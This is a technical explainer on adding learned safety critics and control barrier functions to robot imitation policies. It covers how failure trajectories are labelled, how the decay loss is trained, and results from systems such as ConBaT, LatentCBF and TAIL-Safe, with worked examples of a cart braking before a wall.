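# Steering an Imitation Policy Away from Unsafe Actions with a Learned Safety Critic

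## What a safety critic adds to an imitation policy

An imitation policy is a controller, today usually a neural network, trained on recorded demonstrations to output the action the demonstrator would probably have taken, given the robot's camera and sensor readings. A safety critic is a second network that gives each state, or each pair of a state and an action, a positive number if it is safe and a negative number if it is unsafe. Engineers add the critic to a trained policy without changing the policy, and use the critic's number to adjust individual actions before the robot carries them out. They do this because small copying errors can push the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, and recordings of successful runs contain almost no information about which of those situations are dangerous.

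### How copying errors grow

The simplest way to train an imitation policy is behaviour cloning. An expert performs the task while the state and the expert's action are recorded at every time step, and a supervised learning algorithm then fits a function from states to actions. Supervised learning usually treats its examples as independent, but a robot's next state depends on its last action. A slightly wrong action therefore leads to a state slightly unlike those in the training data, where the policy makes more errors.

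Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the classic bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a task has T steps that each cost between 0 and 1, and a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states the expert visits, then the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound is quadratic in T because the first mistake can happen at any step and may lead to extra cost at every step that remains. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost, whereas mistakes that each affected only one step would add 0.1. Some problems show this quadratic growth, so no better general bound is available.

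Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive, asks the expert for the right action in the states the learner reached, and retrains on the enlarged data. The extra cost then grows with uTε, where u is the most a single mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. In the worst case, u is itself proportional to T and the gain disappears. A crash is such a case because the expert cannot recover from it.

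For continuous actions, such as steering angles and joint movements, an imitator's errors can compound exponentially. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even though disturbances in these systems die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. In the paper's simulation of one such system, random inputs and no input at all both outperformed every learned policy, because the system settled when left alone and the policies disturbed it. With discrete actions, such as words or chess moves, the growth is at most polynomial. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* explains that the discrete guarantees do not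 carry over because they rely on measures of closeness to the expert that are not feasible in continuous control.

Several design choices soften the result. Simchowitz and colleagues find that policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking), diffusion policies, and demonstrations that cover enough of the state space can all avoid the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the same finding that a different learning procedure does not help, and instead changes the form of the policy and the data. These changes only partly solve the problem. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) puts the possible growth in error over H steps at 2^H for ordinary cloning, and at least on the order of (k+1)^(H/k) for chunks of k actions. For 80 steps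 and chunks of 8, that is a factor of about 3.5 billion instead of 10^24. Real robots do far better than these numbers suggest, but even the smaller factor is too large to serve as an assurance.

### What successful demonstrations leave out

Even if compounding error were eliminated, demonstrations alone would still not show which mistakes are dangerous. Suppose a driver demonstrates a hundred times how to stop a cart in front of a wall, always with two metres to spare. The recording would look the same if the wall were a painted curtain, so no algorithm could learn from it alone that stopping late is a disaster in one case and a matter of taste in the other. The usual squared-error loss also penalizes braking slightly too gently as much as braking too hard by the same amount, whether the cart is twenty metres from the wall or at the last point where it can still stop.

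*ConBaT* (Meng, Vemprala and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system for simulated cars, makes the same point by comparing driving with language. A text model can learn grammar from the patterns in its corpus, but driving data show one way of doing the task and rarely include the behaviour a driver should avoid.

A policy's own uncertainty may be a poor warning of unsafe actions. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) trained five copies of a policy from different random initializations to control a robot arm that picks up sweets, and used disagreement between the copies as the danger signal. Over 480 episodes, the signal had an area under the ROC curve of 0.525, where chance is 0.5. The copies tended to agree on the same wrong action. This is one task and one kind of policy, but the result is consistent with the argument that training more copies on the same demonstrations does not supply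 the failures those demonstrations lack.

### The method in five steps

A safety critic gets the missing information from examples of failure. The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. **Label.** Collect runs that ended well and runs that ended in harm, and mark states in them as safe or unsafe.
2. **Train.** Fit the critic to those labels, usually with further terms in the loss that govern how its score may change from one step to the next.
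3. **Predict.** At each decision, take the action that the base policy proposes and estimate the score of the state to which it would lead. A world model (a network that predicts the next state) can supply that state, or the critic can give the score directly from the present state and the action.
4. **Correct.** If the score falls below a threshold, change the action or replace it. Otherwise let it through.
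5. **Test.** Run the policy with and without the critic, and count finished tasks as well as accidents, since a robot that never moves never spills anything.

All of this depends on what the critic's number means. A small example shows why the obvious choice, a number that turns negative once harm has occurred, comes too late to be useful.

### Not yet crashed, but already lost

A cart is d metres from a wall and moves towards it at v metres per second. Every 0.1 seconds its controller picks an acceleration a between −2 and 2 metres per second squared, and the state changes by

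d′ = d − 0.1v and v′ = v + 0.1a.

The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, here those with d below zero. At d = 3 and v = 4 the cart is outside this set, but it cannot stop in time. Braking from speed v at the full 2 m/s² takes v²/4 metres, which is 4 metres at this speed, and the cart has only 3. Even under full braking it will hit the wall about a second later at roughly 2 m/s, and gentler braking would make it hit sooner and faster. This is a doomed state, meaning that the failure has not happened yet but no available action can prevent it. Meng and colleagues speak of "irrecoverable states" when they plot their critic's score in the moments before a simulated crash.

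The safe set contains the states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) requires the set to lie inside the region the safety rule permits and to be control invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, some sequence of controls keeps the system inside it. The set of all states with d above zero meets only the first requirement. Sets smaller than the largest possible safe set can meet both, so a critic that identifies only such a subset is overcautious but not dangerous.

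### The barrier function

Control engineers describe such a set with a barrier function, written h. It is non-negative on the safe set, and at every state there some available action keeps it from falling faster than a set rate. For the cart, take the distance to the wall minus the braking distance:

h = d − v²/4.

At d = 3 and v = 4 this gives h = −1, one metre short.

In continuous time the condition is that some action achieves

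dh/dt ≥ −α h,

with α a positive constant. The standard reference is *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), by Aaron Ames and colleagues. Computers act in steps, and Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, developed the idea for that case. The discrete condition is that some action achieves

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) h(now),

with α between 0 and 1. Here α is the decay rate, the share of the barrier value that the system may lose in one step. Notation varies. *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) writes η for the same quantity, while Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, write α for the share kept, so that their settings of 0.85 and 0.925 are decay rates of 0.15 and 0.075.

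If h starts at or above zero and every executed action meets the condition, then after t steps h is at least (1 − α)^t times its starting value. That product can shrink towards zero but cannot become negative, so the system never leaves the safe set, which contains no failures. The same argument holds in continuous time with the factor e^(−αt). The closer the system is to the edge of the safe set, the less h may decrease per step, so a cart following this rule slows down gradually instead of braking hard at the boundary.

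A valid barrier function guarantees that some action meets the condition, but the base policy may still propose one that fails. At d = 5 and v = 4 the cart has h = 1, and with α = 0.1 the next value of h must be at least 0.9. Full braking gives 0.99 and passes. Coasting gives 0.6 and braking at 1 m/s² gives 0.80, so both fail. To pass, the cart must brake at about 1.53 m/s² or harder. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes controlled invariance, which requires that a suitable controller exists, from forward invariance, which holds or fails for one particular controller. Steps 3 and 4 of the method are meant to get from controlled invariance to forward invariance.

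In *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022), Tonkens and Herbert call a function that is positive inside a set and zero on its edge a *candidate*. To be a barrier function, it must also pass the test on how fast it falls. The cart's h narrowly fails this test. Under full braking, the update rules give h′ = h − 0.01, a loss of a centimetre per step, but α = 0.1 permits a loss of only 0.1h, so no action passes when h is below 0.1. This happens because a controller acting in steps needs v²/4 + v/20 metres to stop, which is 4.2 metres from 4 m/s rather than 4. Subtracting the longer distance fixes the function. The cart's flaw amounts to centimetres and can be found with a page of algebra, but a flaw in a trained network could be any size, and there is no equivalent algebra for finding it.

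Outside the safe set, the condition instead requires a partial recovery. At h = −1, the next value would have to be at least −0.9, but the doomed cart can reach only −1.01. Nakamura and colleagues note that recent work therefore imposes the inequality only where h is non-negative. This preserves the safety argument but no longer guarantees a return to the safe set.

A learned critic only approximates h, and the two-line argument fails at the first state where the critic overestimates safety. Ahmed and Begum therefore claim only an "empirical safe set". Nakamura and colleagues say that their learned components rule out formal guarantees, and the first limitation Meng and colleagues list for their method is wrong scores on unfamiliar data.

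### ConBaT, LatentCBF and TAIL-Safe

ConBaT is an early version of the method in this form. Meng and colleagues at MIT and Microsoft froze PACT, a small transformer that predicts a car's next action and state from its last 16 steps, and added a critic. The policy and critic together had about 360,000 parameters. They were tested on two simulated cars. The first races on a track two metres wide, observes its distance and angle from the centre line, and chooses a steering angle; its data comprise 711 safe and 289 unsafe trajectories. The second drives through a mapped office with a 720-beam laser scanner, and its data comprise 7,550 safe and 2,450 unsafe trajectories. On the racing track used for training, all 128 runs of the base policy crashed within 1,000 steps, while none did with the critic. In the office, the critic cut collisions from 35% of runs to 18%. These results are now mainly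 of historical interest.

LatentCBF, a system from Nakamura and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, runs on a real robot arm that has to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. A spill is hard to define with a formula but easy to see in a camera image. The base policy is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, and it was trained on 215 demonstrations. The team deliberately included grasps at the closed end of the bag, which can spill the sweets, so the policy learned some harmful behaviour along with the task. Over 60 runs, the base policy alone lifted the bag safely 38% of the time and spilled the sweets in the other runs. With the critic, it succeeded 80% of the time, stalled 20% of the time and never spilled. These averages depend on the mix of starting positions. The team chose one that reliably led to spills, one that reliably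 led to safe lifts and one that could lead to either.

TAIL-Safe, which Ahmed and Begum of the University of New Hampshire presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026, also guards a real arm. The arm picks a particular sweet out of a clutter or carries an object to a bowl. Its base policy learned each task from 45 demonstrations and uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that follows a learned velocity field from noise to an action. The failures come from about 500 runs per task in a simulator rebuilt from photographs, roughly 40% of which went wrong. The critic predicts whether this particular policy will complete the task, so a clumsy but harmless grasp also counts as unsafe. With objects shifted by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30 degrees, the range covered in the simulated runs, success rose from between 20% and 25% to 100%, over 200 simulated and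 50 real runs per condition. The baseline figures need some caution because they cannot be plain counts over the stated runs. A rate of 25.0% in 50 real runs would mean 12.5 successes, and 23.3% of 200 simulated runs would mean 46.6.

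## Collecting and labelling safe and unsafe trajectories

A recording of a run shows whether it ended in harm, but not when the harm became unavoidable. Every labelling method has to estimate that moment or work without knowing it.

### When a failed run became doomed

Suppose the cart from the earlier example starts 39.5 metres from the wall and coasts at 4 m/s until it hits. At ten steps per second, the recording has 100 states, and only the last is in the failure set. The cart needs 4.2 metres to stop, so the ten states before the crash are doomed. Full braking from any of the first 89 states would have prevented the crash.

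The two simplest labelling rules both mislabel part of this run. If engineers label the whole run unsafe, they mislabel 89 recoverable states, many of which also appear in safe runs with the opposite label. If they label only the crash unsafe, they mislabel the ten states in which the crash was already unavoidable, and the critic learns to flag danger too late to prevent a crash.

A person can watch the recording and mark each camera frame in which harm is visible. This works for harms such as spilt sweets, but a viewer of the cart's run would mark only one of the 100 frames. These marks define a margin function, a score of the present state alone that is negative exactly when the harm has happened. They are good labels for the failure set, but another method is needed to identify which of the other states make failure unavoidable.

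### Leaving the doubtful states out

In ConBaT's data, Meng and colleagues label every state of a safe trajectory as safe. In an unsafe trajectory of L states, they label the first L − 2T as safe and only the last as unsafe, where T is the context length, the number of steps the transformer takes in at once. They leave the states in between unlabelled. With L = 100 and T = 16, an unsafe trajectory yields 68 safe states, 31 unlabelled ones and 1 unsafe one.

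This rule makes no mistakes on the cart's run. All ten doomed states fall in the unlabelled stretch, along with 21 recoverable ones that the critic could have used. But the length of the unlabelled stretch is set by the transformer's memory, not by the speed and brakes that determine how long the cart is doomed. A cart coasting at 20 m/s needs 101 metres to stop and covers 2 metres per step, so it is doomed for about 50 steps before it crashes. The rule would label about 20 of those states safe. Anyone who applies it to a new machine should first check how long that machine can be doomed before it crashes.

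The rule also produces very few unsafe labels. At about 100 steps each, the 711 safe and 289 unsafe racing trajectories give

711 × 100 + 289 × 68 = 90,752 safe states

against 289 unsafe ones, or roughly 314 to 1. (The team trained on a random 800 of the 1,000 trajectories, which shrinks both counts but hardly changes the ratio.) The same sum for the office data, with runs of about 110 steps, gives 417 to 1. A critic that called every state safe would be right on 99.7% of the racing labels, so accuracy over all labelled states is useless as a measure of quality. ConBaT's loss averages the safe and the unsafe states separately, so that the rare class counts as much as the common one.

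### Whose failures?

The failures in ConBaT's data come from a planner, not from the policy that the critic will guard. Meng and colleagues generated their trajectories with this planner, which searches for collision-free paths between random start and goal points. To get crashes, they randomly lowered its safety threshold on the racing track and perturbed it slightly in the office.

A planner with too small a margin still drives competently, so it would probably crash by cutting a corner too closely and clipping the edge at a shallow angle. An imitation policy's compounding errors may instead leave the car pointing straight at a wall. If the training data contain mostly planner crashes, the critic has to extrapolate to the policy's crashes. The two kinds can't differ much on the racing track, where the state is just two numbers, but they can differ more in the office, where the car's laser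 scan has 1,440. The critic removed every crash on the track and only about half in the office, which fits this explanation, though the office is also harder to drive in.

TAIL-Safe gets its failures by running the trained policy in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the scene that can render what the robot's camera would see. Ahmed and Begum take 100 photographs for the twin in about 5 minutes and reconstruct the scene in another 15. They then disturb the policy by moving and turning the objects, adding random noise, and pushing it towards the estimated edge of the safe set, where labels are most informative. Collecting the runs takes about two hours.

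The policy fails by grasping at the wrong angle, reaching for the wrong place, picking the wrong sweet, blocking the camera's view of the target with its own gripper, or taking hold of the object and then moving off course. These failures are very different from those of a careless planner, and it would be hard to anticipate and script them all.

The twin handles physical contact poorly because it models how the arm moves and how things look, but not friction or force. Ahmed and Begum report that the twin had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. Such errors label unsafe behaviour as safe, and they cluster around the moment of contact, when a grasp succeeds or fails.

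### Judging a run by its outcome

TAIL-Safe's labels also serve a different purpose. ConBaT's rule is meant to separate states where failure is unavoidable from those that some action can still rescue. TAIL-Safe's critic only has to predict whether this particular policy will succeed, which a run of the policy shows directly. Ahmed and Begum compute the training targets backwards from +1 for success or −1 for failure, and every state in a failed run gets a negative target. Applied to the cart, this rule would mislabel 89 states. Here it is consistent, because the policy is deterministic and did fail from every state in the failed run. The drawback is that the critic may flag a run as unsafe early, when a small change of action later would have been enough.

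The imbalance also reverses in the 270 runs that the team used for its ablation tests, where 8,133 states count as safe and 18,844 as unsafe.

An outcome alone does not show how well things are going at a given step. For that, Ahmed and Begum compute three scores:

- **Visibility** is high when the points of the target object lie near the centre of the camera image, and falls towards the edges.
- **Recognizability** measures how close the present image is to those in the demonstrations, in the features of the policy's own vision network.
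- **Graspability** compares the pose that the gripper would have after the action with the nearest good grasp of the object.

A small network combines them into one number,

m = w₁ · visibility + w₂ · recognizability + w₃ · graspability − τ,

where the weights sum to one and depend on the state, and τ is a learned threshold. (The paper writes h for this number, which here would suggest a barrier function.) The weights have to vary because a gripper that closes on a sweet necessarily hides it from view. Low visibility is a bad sign during the approach and normal during the grasp.

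With equal weights, the combined score labelled all 270 runs unsafe, including the 152 that had succeeded. With the learned weights, it labelled 268 correctly and missed two failures. This is good evidence that fixed weights do not work, but weaker evidence that the learned weights will work on new runs, since the team appears to have trained the network on the same 270 runs. The criteria also assume that the robot grasps something, so pouring or pushing would require a different third criterion.

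### Learning from runs that nobody has labelled step by step

Multiple-instance learning is a set of techniques for data in which labels apply to groups of items, called bags, rather than to single items. A bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive. A failed run seems a natural bag of states, since at least one of them was bad and nobody knows exactly which.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran) uses larger bags, each a set of K trajectories. Some bags are drawn from 50 trajectories known to break a safety limit, and the others from 200 unlabelled trajectories, some good and some bad. A network assigns each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1, and a bag's score is the average total cost of its trajectories, with later steps discounted. Training pushes the scores of bags from the first group above those of the unlabelled bags.

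The comparison is sound only if the unlabelled bag contains something better. If a share p of the unlabelled runs is good, a bag of K contains at least one good run with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

For p = 0.1, that is 10% with single runs, 81% with K = 16 and more than 99.99% with K = 128. In a simulated swimming task, Burnwal and colleagues found that larger bags led to safer policies, up to a size beyond which the policies got no safer. Large bags also let them train on pieces of ten steps or fewer. A short piece of a bad run may be harmless, but the average over many pieces is still worse.

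This approach needs very little labelling, but it provides less information than a critic requires because the training signal concerns only total costs. A network could rank the cart's run correctly by assigning the cost to the ten doomed states, to the crash, or to coasting in general. Three of the six benchmark tasks set a speed limit, and a breach is immediately visible in the state, so these tasks do not test whether the network can find the point of no return.

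The same team's later system, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), partly achieves this. It compares single trajectories and allows the unlabelled ones to be unsafe to any degree. It then trains another network to predict the discounted sum of future costs, so that a step that looks harmless gets a high value if high costs usually follow. However, both systems use what they learn to train a new policy, not to correct the actions of an existing one.

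### Methods that start from safe demonstrations only

Some methods use no recorded failures at all. They infer what the expert was avoiding.

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, assume access to a model of the system's dynamics and a reference controller that pursues the goal without regard for safety. This controller would drive through an obstacle that the expert goes round, so states that only the controller visits are suspect. The method repeatedly runs the controller while blocking it from states that the current constraint forbids, then raises the constraint's value on the states the controller still reaches and lowers it on the expert's states. The final constraint labels new runs of the unblocked controller, and those labels train the critic.

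In the ideal case, this procedure identifies when failure became unavoidable. An expert who never fails also never enters a state from which failure is unavoidable, so the demonstrations contain no such states. Yang and Sibai rely on a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal version of the procedure recovers exactly the set of these states. They test how far a real version falls short by comparing its labels with labels from a known barrier function.

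| Simulated task | Inferred labels: collisions / successes (%) | True labels: collisions / successes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at fixed speed | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The inferred labels do nearly as well on the pendulum and the car, but much worse on the quadrotor, which has six state variables. A slower version of the training cut the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3%. The results also depend heavily on the constraint value above which a state counts as unsafe. The team set this threshold separately for each task, between 0.3 and 0.6, and suggests searching for the best value on validation data. If that search uses collision rates, the method still requires someone to define a collision.

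Castañeda and colleagues proposed in-distribution barrier functions, which treat unfamiliar states as unsafe. As Yang and Sibai describe it, the method fits a policy to the demonstrations, picks actions to which this policy assigns low probability, simulates one step, and labels the resulting state unsafe. Where demonstrations are dense, that state is often very close to one the expert visited, so the two labels contradict each other. Yang and Sibai, who developed a competing method, report that in-distribution barrier functions had a 65.7% collision rate in their quadrotor test. They expect contradictory labels to be less of a problem in systems with many state variables.

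In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) use a blunter rule: they label every state the expert visits as safe and every state the learner visits as unsafe. They train a barrier function to separate the two while the learner tries to imitate the expert. Many of these labels are wrong, and more become wrong as the learner improves and its states come to resemble the expert's. The barrier still reduced collisions in tests on a real robot car, with 20 trials per variant. Without it, two existing imitation methods collided in 10 and 6 trials and never reached the goal. With it, neither collided, although one reached the goal only once and the other 13 times. Zero collisions in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The researchers warn that the barrier may forbid safe behaviour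 that is missing from the demonstrations.

These methods reduce the need for labels more than the need for failures. Vishwakarma and colleagues trained in a simulator where the learner could run into randomly placed obstacles, and Yang and Sibai simulated a controller that ignores safety. Someone with a good simulator can use these methods, but could often record labelled failures in it too.

### How many failures a critic needs

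A critic may need only a few examples of failure when the state is simple. Meng and colleagues trained critics for the racing car on different shares of their unsafe trajectories and ran each critic 128 times.

| Share of unsafe trajectories used (%) | Collision rate (%) | Crashes in 128 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.47 | 7 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 5 |
| 25 | 1.56 | 2 |
| 50 | 3.91 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 1 |

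Without a critic all 128 runs crashed, so about a dozen recorded failures brought most of the benefit. The other differences in the table are weak evidence. One crash changes the crash rate by 0.78 percentage points, and the apparent setback at 50% amounts to three crashes. If the runs are independent, even a gap of 7 crashes to 1 would arise by chance about once in fifteen comparisons. The paper's main result for the full data is a 0% crash rate, one crash fewer than in this table.

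Meng and colleagues also report a 100% collision rate for a critic trained without unsafe data. The other figures in that row, including the running time, are identical to those of the base policy alone. The row therefore appears to show the results of using no critic, so it is not evidence of how a critic trained only on safe states would perform.

In the office, the full training set had 2,131 crashes. Meng and colleagues report that with just 21 of them, the critic improved the base policy's rate of safe runs by 9%. If this means percentage points, it is about half the 17-point gain from the full set. With those 21 crashes, the critic also beat all but one of the other methods they tried, several of which learn by trial and error and crash many times in the process. The exception was SAC, a reinforcement learning method, which was 1% ahead. With 106 crashes, the critic overtook SAC too.

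These counts come from cars with one control, the steering angle, and one way to fail. A robot arm can fail in many ways, and each probably needs its own examples. The unsafe runs also improved ConBaT's performance when they were added to the world model's training data, while the policy trained only on safe runs.

### Declaring something else unsafe

Since the labels alone define what the critic treats as unsafe, engineers can change that definition without changing the policy. Meng and colleagues tested this with a deliberately odd rule that made driving in a straight line unsafe. They suggest such a rule could suit an amusement ride meant to make its passengers dizzy. They labelled every straight segment in a new set of trajectories unsafe and trained a new critic, leaving the policy, the world model and the transformer unchanged. In the plotted runs, the car weaves along straight corridors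 instead of driving directly down them.

The plots show that a critic can impose a rule its base policy never learned, but they don't give rates of straight driving or collisions. The new rule is also easier to label than a crash. The straight segment is itself the violation, and the car can end it at any moment by turning the wheel, so there is no earlier period in which the violation has become unavoidable. Speed limits and forbidden areas may be nearly as easy to label for slow machines, but labels for fast or heavy ones must allow for the time it takes to slow down or turn away.

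## Training a critic from labels and a limit on how fast its score may fall

In a failed run, ConBaT's labels specify the sign of the critic's score only for the early steps and the crash itself. The steps in between, during which the crash becomes unavoidable, are unlabeled. Meng and colleagues therefore add a second training signal, which penalizes scores that fall too fast from one recorded step to the next.

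### Two phases of training

In the first phase, the team trains the base network, which consists of the layers that turn observations and actions into vectors, the transformer, the policy head that outputs an action, and the world model. This takes 10 passes through the racing data or 50 through the office data. In the second phase, they freeze these parts and add two small critic heads, which train for another 10 passes. One head, written C, scores the present state. The other scores the state an action would lead to, and a separate loss term keeps it consistent with C. For the office car, the heads add about 50,000 parameters to the base network's 310,000, and about one hour to an 11-hour training run.

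The critic's input is a vector of 64 numbers that the frozen transformer computes from the last 16 steps, not the laser scan itself. Freezing the transformer lets engineers replace the critic without changing the policy, but it also limits the critic to the information preserved in the first phase. If a detail of the scan matters for safety but not for predicting the next action or state, the transformer may have discarded it. This may be why training on unsafe runs in the first phase helped the world model.

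The recipe also works with other base networks, though less well. Meng and colleagues repeated both phases with three of them, and ran each policy 128 times in the office with and without its critic. With the critic, crashes fell from 44 to 37 for a plain feedforward network, from 68 to 61 and from 45 to 40 for two kinds of recurrent network, and from 45 to 23 for the transformer. Each figure with a critic is the best of 50 settings of the step that corrects the action, so the reductions of five to seven crashes may come partly from that search, but the transformer's reduction of 22 is too large to dismiss in this way.

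### The classification loss

The labels enter training through a hinge loss, which penalizes a score until it is on the correct side of zero by a chosen margin. With ConBaT's margin of 1, the loss is

average over safe states of max(1 − C, 0) + average over unsafe states of max(1 + C, 0).

A safe state with a score of 1.5 adds nothing to its average. A score of 0.4 has the right sign but falls short of the margin, so it adds 0.6, and a score of −0.2 adds 1.2. An unsafe state adds 0 at a score of −1.3, 0.5 at −0.5 and 1.3 at 0.3. The margin keeps the critic from separating the two classes by only a tiny amount. Beyond the margin, the score can keep growing, unlike the output of an ordinary probability classifier, which flattens out near 0 and 1.

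If this loss is used alone, a critic can bring it to zero by giving −1 to the last state of a failed run and 1 to every earlier state, but its warning would come too late to be useful.

### The decay loss

The second loss is a penalized form of the discrete barrier condition. For each recorded pair of successive states, it is

max((1 − α) · C(now) − C(next), 0),

where α is the decay rate, set to 0.1. The score may therefore fall by 10% in a step without penalty. It may also rise by any amount, since a sudden improvement in safety is no problem. The total loss gives the classification loss a weight of 1, the decay loss a weight of 5 and the consistency term a weight of 1.

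| C(now) | C(next) | 0.9 · C(now) − C(next) | Decay loss | Loss times 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | −2.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The fourth row is the useless critic's sudden drop at the crash, which now incurs a penalty of 9.5. The loss is meant to penalize such a drop heavily, so that training lowers the scores of the states that lead up to a crash. Meng and colleagues plot one office run in which the score declines from about step 100, before the car crashes between steps 120 and 125. The last row shows a side effect, which is that a score that stays at −1 is still penalized because the condition requires negative scores to rise.

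### Recorded actions are not the best actions

A barrier function has to satisfy the decay condition for at least one available action. The decay loss applies the condition to the recorded action, which in a failed run may be the action that caused the crash.

The cart shows the difference. Its corrected barrier function is h = d − v²/4 − v/20, the distance to the wall minus the distance the cart needs to stop. In the run where it coasts into the wall at 4 m/s, h falls by 0.4 per step. A decay rate of 0.1 lets h fall by at most 0.1h per step, so coasting meets the condition only while h is at least 4. At 6.3 metres from the wall, h is 2.1 and coasting lowers it to 1.7, but the condition requires at least 1.89. The penalty is therefore 0.19, even though full braking would have kept h at 2.1. Over the whole run, the loss penalizes this valid barrier function on 20 of the 99 steps, and on 10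 of those the cart could still have stopped before the wall. Training can reduce such penalties by lowering the scores of earlier states, which makes the critic more cautious than a barrier function needs to be.

Some penalty is unavoidable on a recorded crash. The labels require a positive score early in the run and −1 at the end, but a score that starts positive and meets the condition at every step never becomes negative, as with a barrier function. A critic that fits the labels must therefore break the condition somewhere, and training determines only where along the run this happens.

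Take a failed run of 100 states in which the 68th is the last with a safe label, 32 steps before the crash. Suppose the score is 1 at that state and −1 at the crash. Added up over those 32 steps, the decay loss for three possible paths is:

- 1.90 if the score stays at 1 and drops at the last step;
- 2.03 if it falls in a straight line;
- 1.03 if it loses 10% per step, reaches 0.04 just before the crash, and then drops to −1.

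No path has a lower loss than the third, so the loss favours an early warning, but a weak one, in which the score falls gradually towards zero and need not turn negative before the crash. A filter that acts only on negative scores could miss this warning, while a threshold of 0.2 would catch it 16 steps before the crash. A real critic also has to give similar scores to similar states in safe runs, so its scores will not follow this path exactly.

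This calculation assumes that the decay loss covers the unlabelled steps before the crash, but the paper leaves that unclear. Meng and colleagues apply the loss to all "collected" states, which they define as the safe-labelled and unsafe-labelled states together. Taken literally, this definition excludes the unlabelled steps in the middle of every failed run. Because the crash has no next state, no penalty would then connect it to the steps before it, and any early warning would have to come from the network's tendency to score similar states alike. But the team also says that the loss produces the decline before a crash, which makes more sense if the loss includes the unlabelled steps. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between the two versions, because they train different critics.

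Yang and Sibai use the same kind of hinge losses but apply the decay condition only where both the present and the next state are labeled safe. This removes the contradiction at the crossing from safe to unsafe, but nine of the cart's coasting steps between recoverable states would still break the condition and be penalized unfairly. Their critic doesn't need the decay condition at the crossing because its labels are meant to mark states as unsafe once a crash is unavoidable. ConBaT labels only the crash itself as unsafe, so its critic depends on the decay loss for advance warning.

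### Too little decay loss, and too much

Meng and colleagues trained critics for the office car with different weights on the decay loss, all on the same base policy. Each run lasted up to 5,000 steps.

| Weight of the decay loss | Collision rate (%) | Average run length (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 35 | 3,453 |
| 0 | 63 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 88 | 2,087 |
| 0.2 | 88 | 2,004 |
| 0.5 | 76 | 2,263 |
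| 1 | 66 | 2,992 |
| 2 | 91 | 2,148 |
| 5 | 18 | 4,272 |
| 10 | 23 | 3,944 |
| 20 | 30 | 3,655 |
| 50 | 35 | 3,453 |

The paper prints the collision rates as fractions, such as 0.35 and 0.18, but labels them as percentages in the heading. They must be fractions, because the comparison of base networks gives 35.16% and 17.97% for the same two conditions, with identical run lengths.

With a weight of 2 or less, every critic made the car crash more often than it did with no critic. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the score falling too late for the car to avoid danger. A late warning could explain why a critic fails to help, but it alone should leave the collision rate near 35%. To raise the rate to 91%, the critic must have changed actions that would otherwise have been harmless. One likely cause is that the correction follows the slope of the critic's score. Where neither labels nor the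 decay loss has shaped that slope, it may be as likely to point towards a wall as away from one. The settings of the correction step may also have suited the critic trained with a weight of 5 better than the others.

Adding a safety critic can make a policy less safe, even if the critic's classification loss is low. The critic trained only to fit the labels and stay consistent, with no decay loss, nearly doubled the collision rate.

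At the other end of the table, the row for a weight of 50 matches the base policy's row exactly, including the average run length to a hundredth of a step. Unless someone copied the row by mistake, this critic never changed the outcome of a run. The losses may explain this. A critic that gives every state the same score, anywhere from 0 to 1, has a decay loss of zero and a classification loss of 2. If the weight on the decay loss is large enough, such a critic has the lowest total loss, and if its score is above the threshold, it never rejects an action. Meng and colleagues also say that too large a weight harms the classification. This harm suggests that the decay loss did cover the unlabelled steps, because otherwise a critic could satisfy both losses on every run and a large weight would do less damage.

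The best weight is uncertain because the table gives only one figure for each. As the weight rises from 0.2 to 2, the collision rate drops from 88% to 66% and then climbs to 91%. These swings probably reflect chance differences between training runs as well as the weight itself. The team chose 5 because it had the lowest collision rate of the ten weights compared, so its 18% may be somewhat lower than the rate it would typically produce. Weights of 5 and 10 differ by about six crashes in 128 runs, which could easily be due to chance.

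### When a barrier learned from samples is valid

A low loss shows at most that a critic behaves well on recorded states, but a safety guarantee also requires it to behave well between them. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) derives conditions under which good behavior on the recorded states implies good behavior between them.

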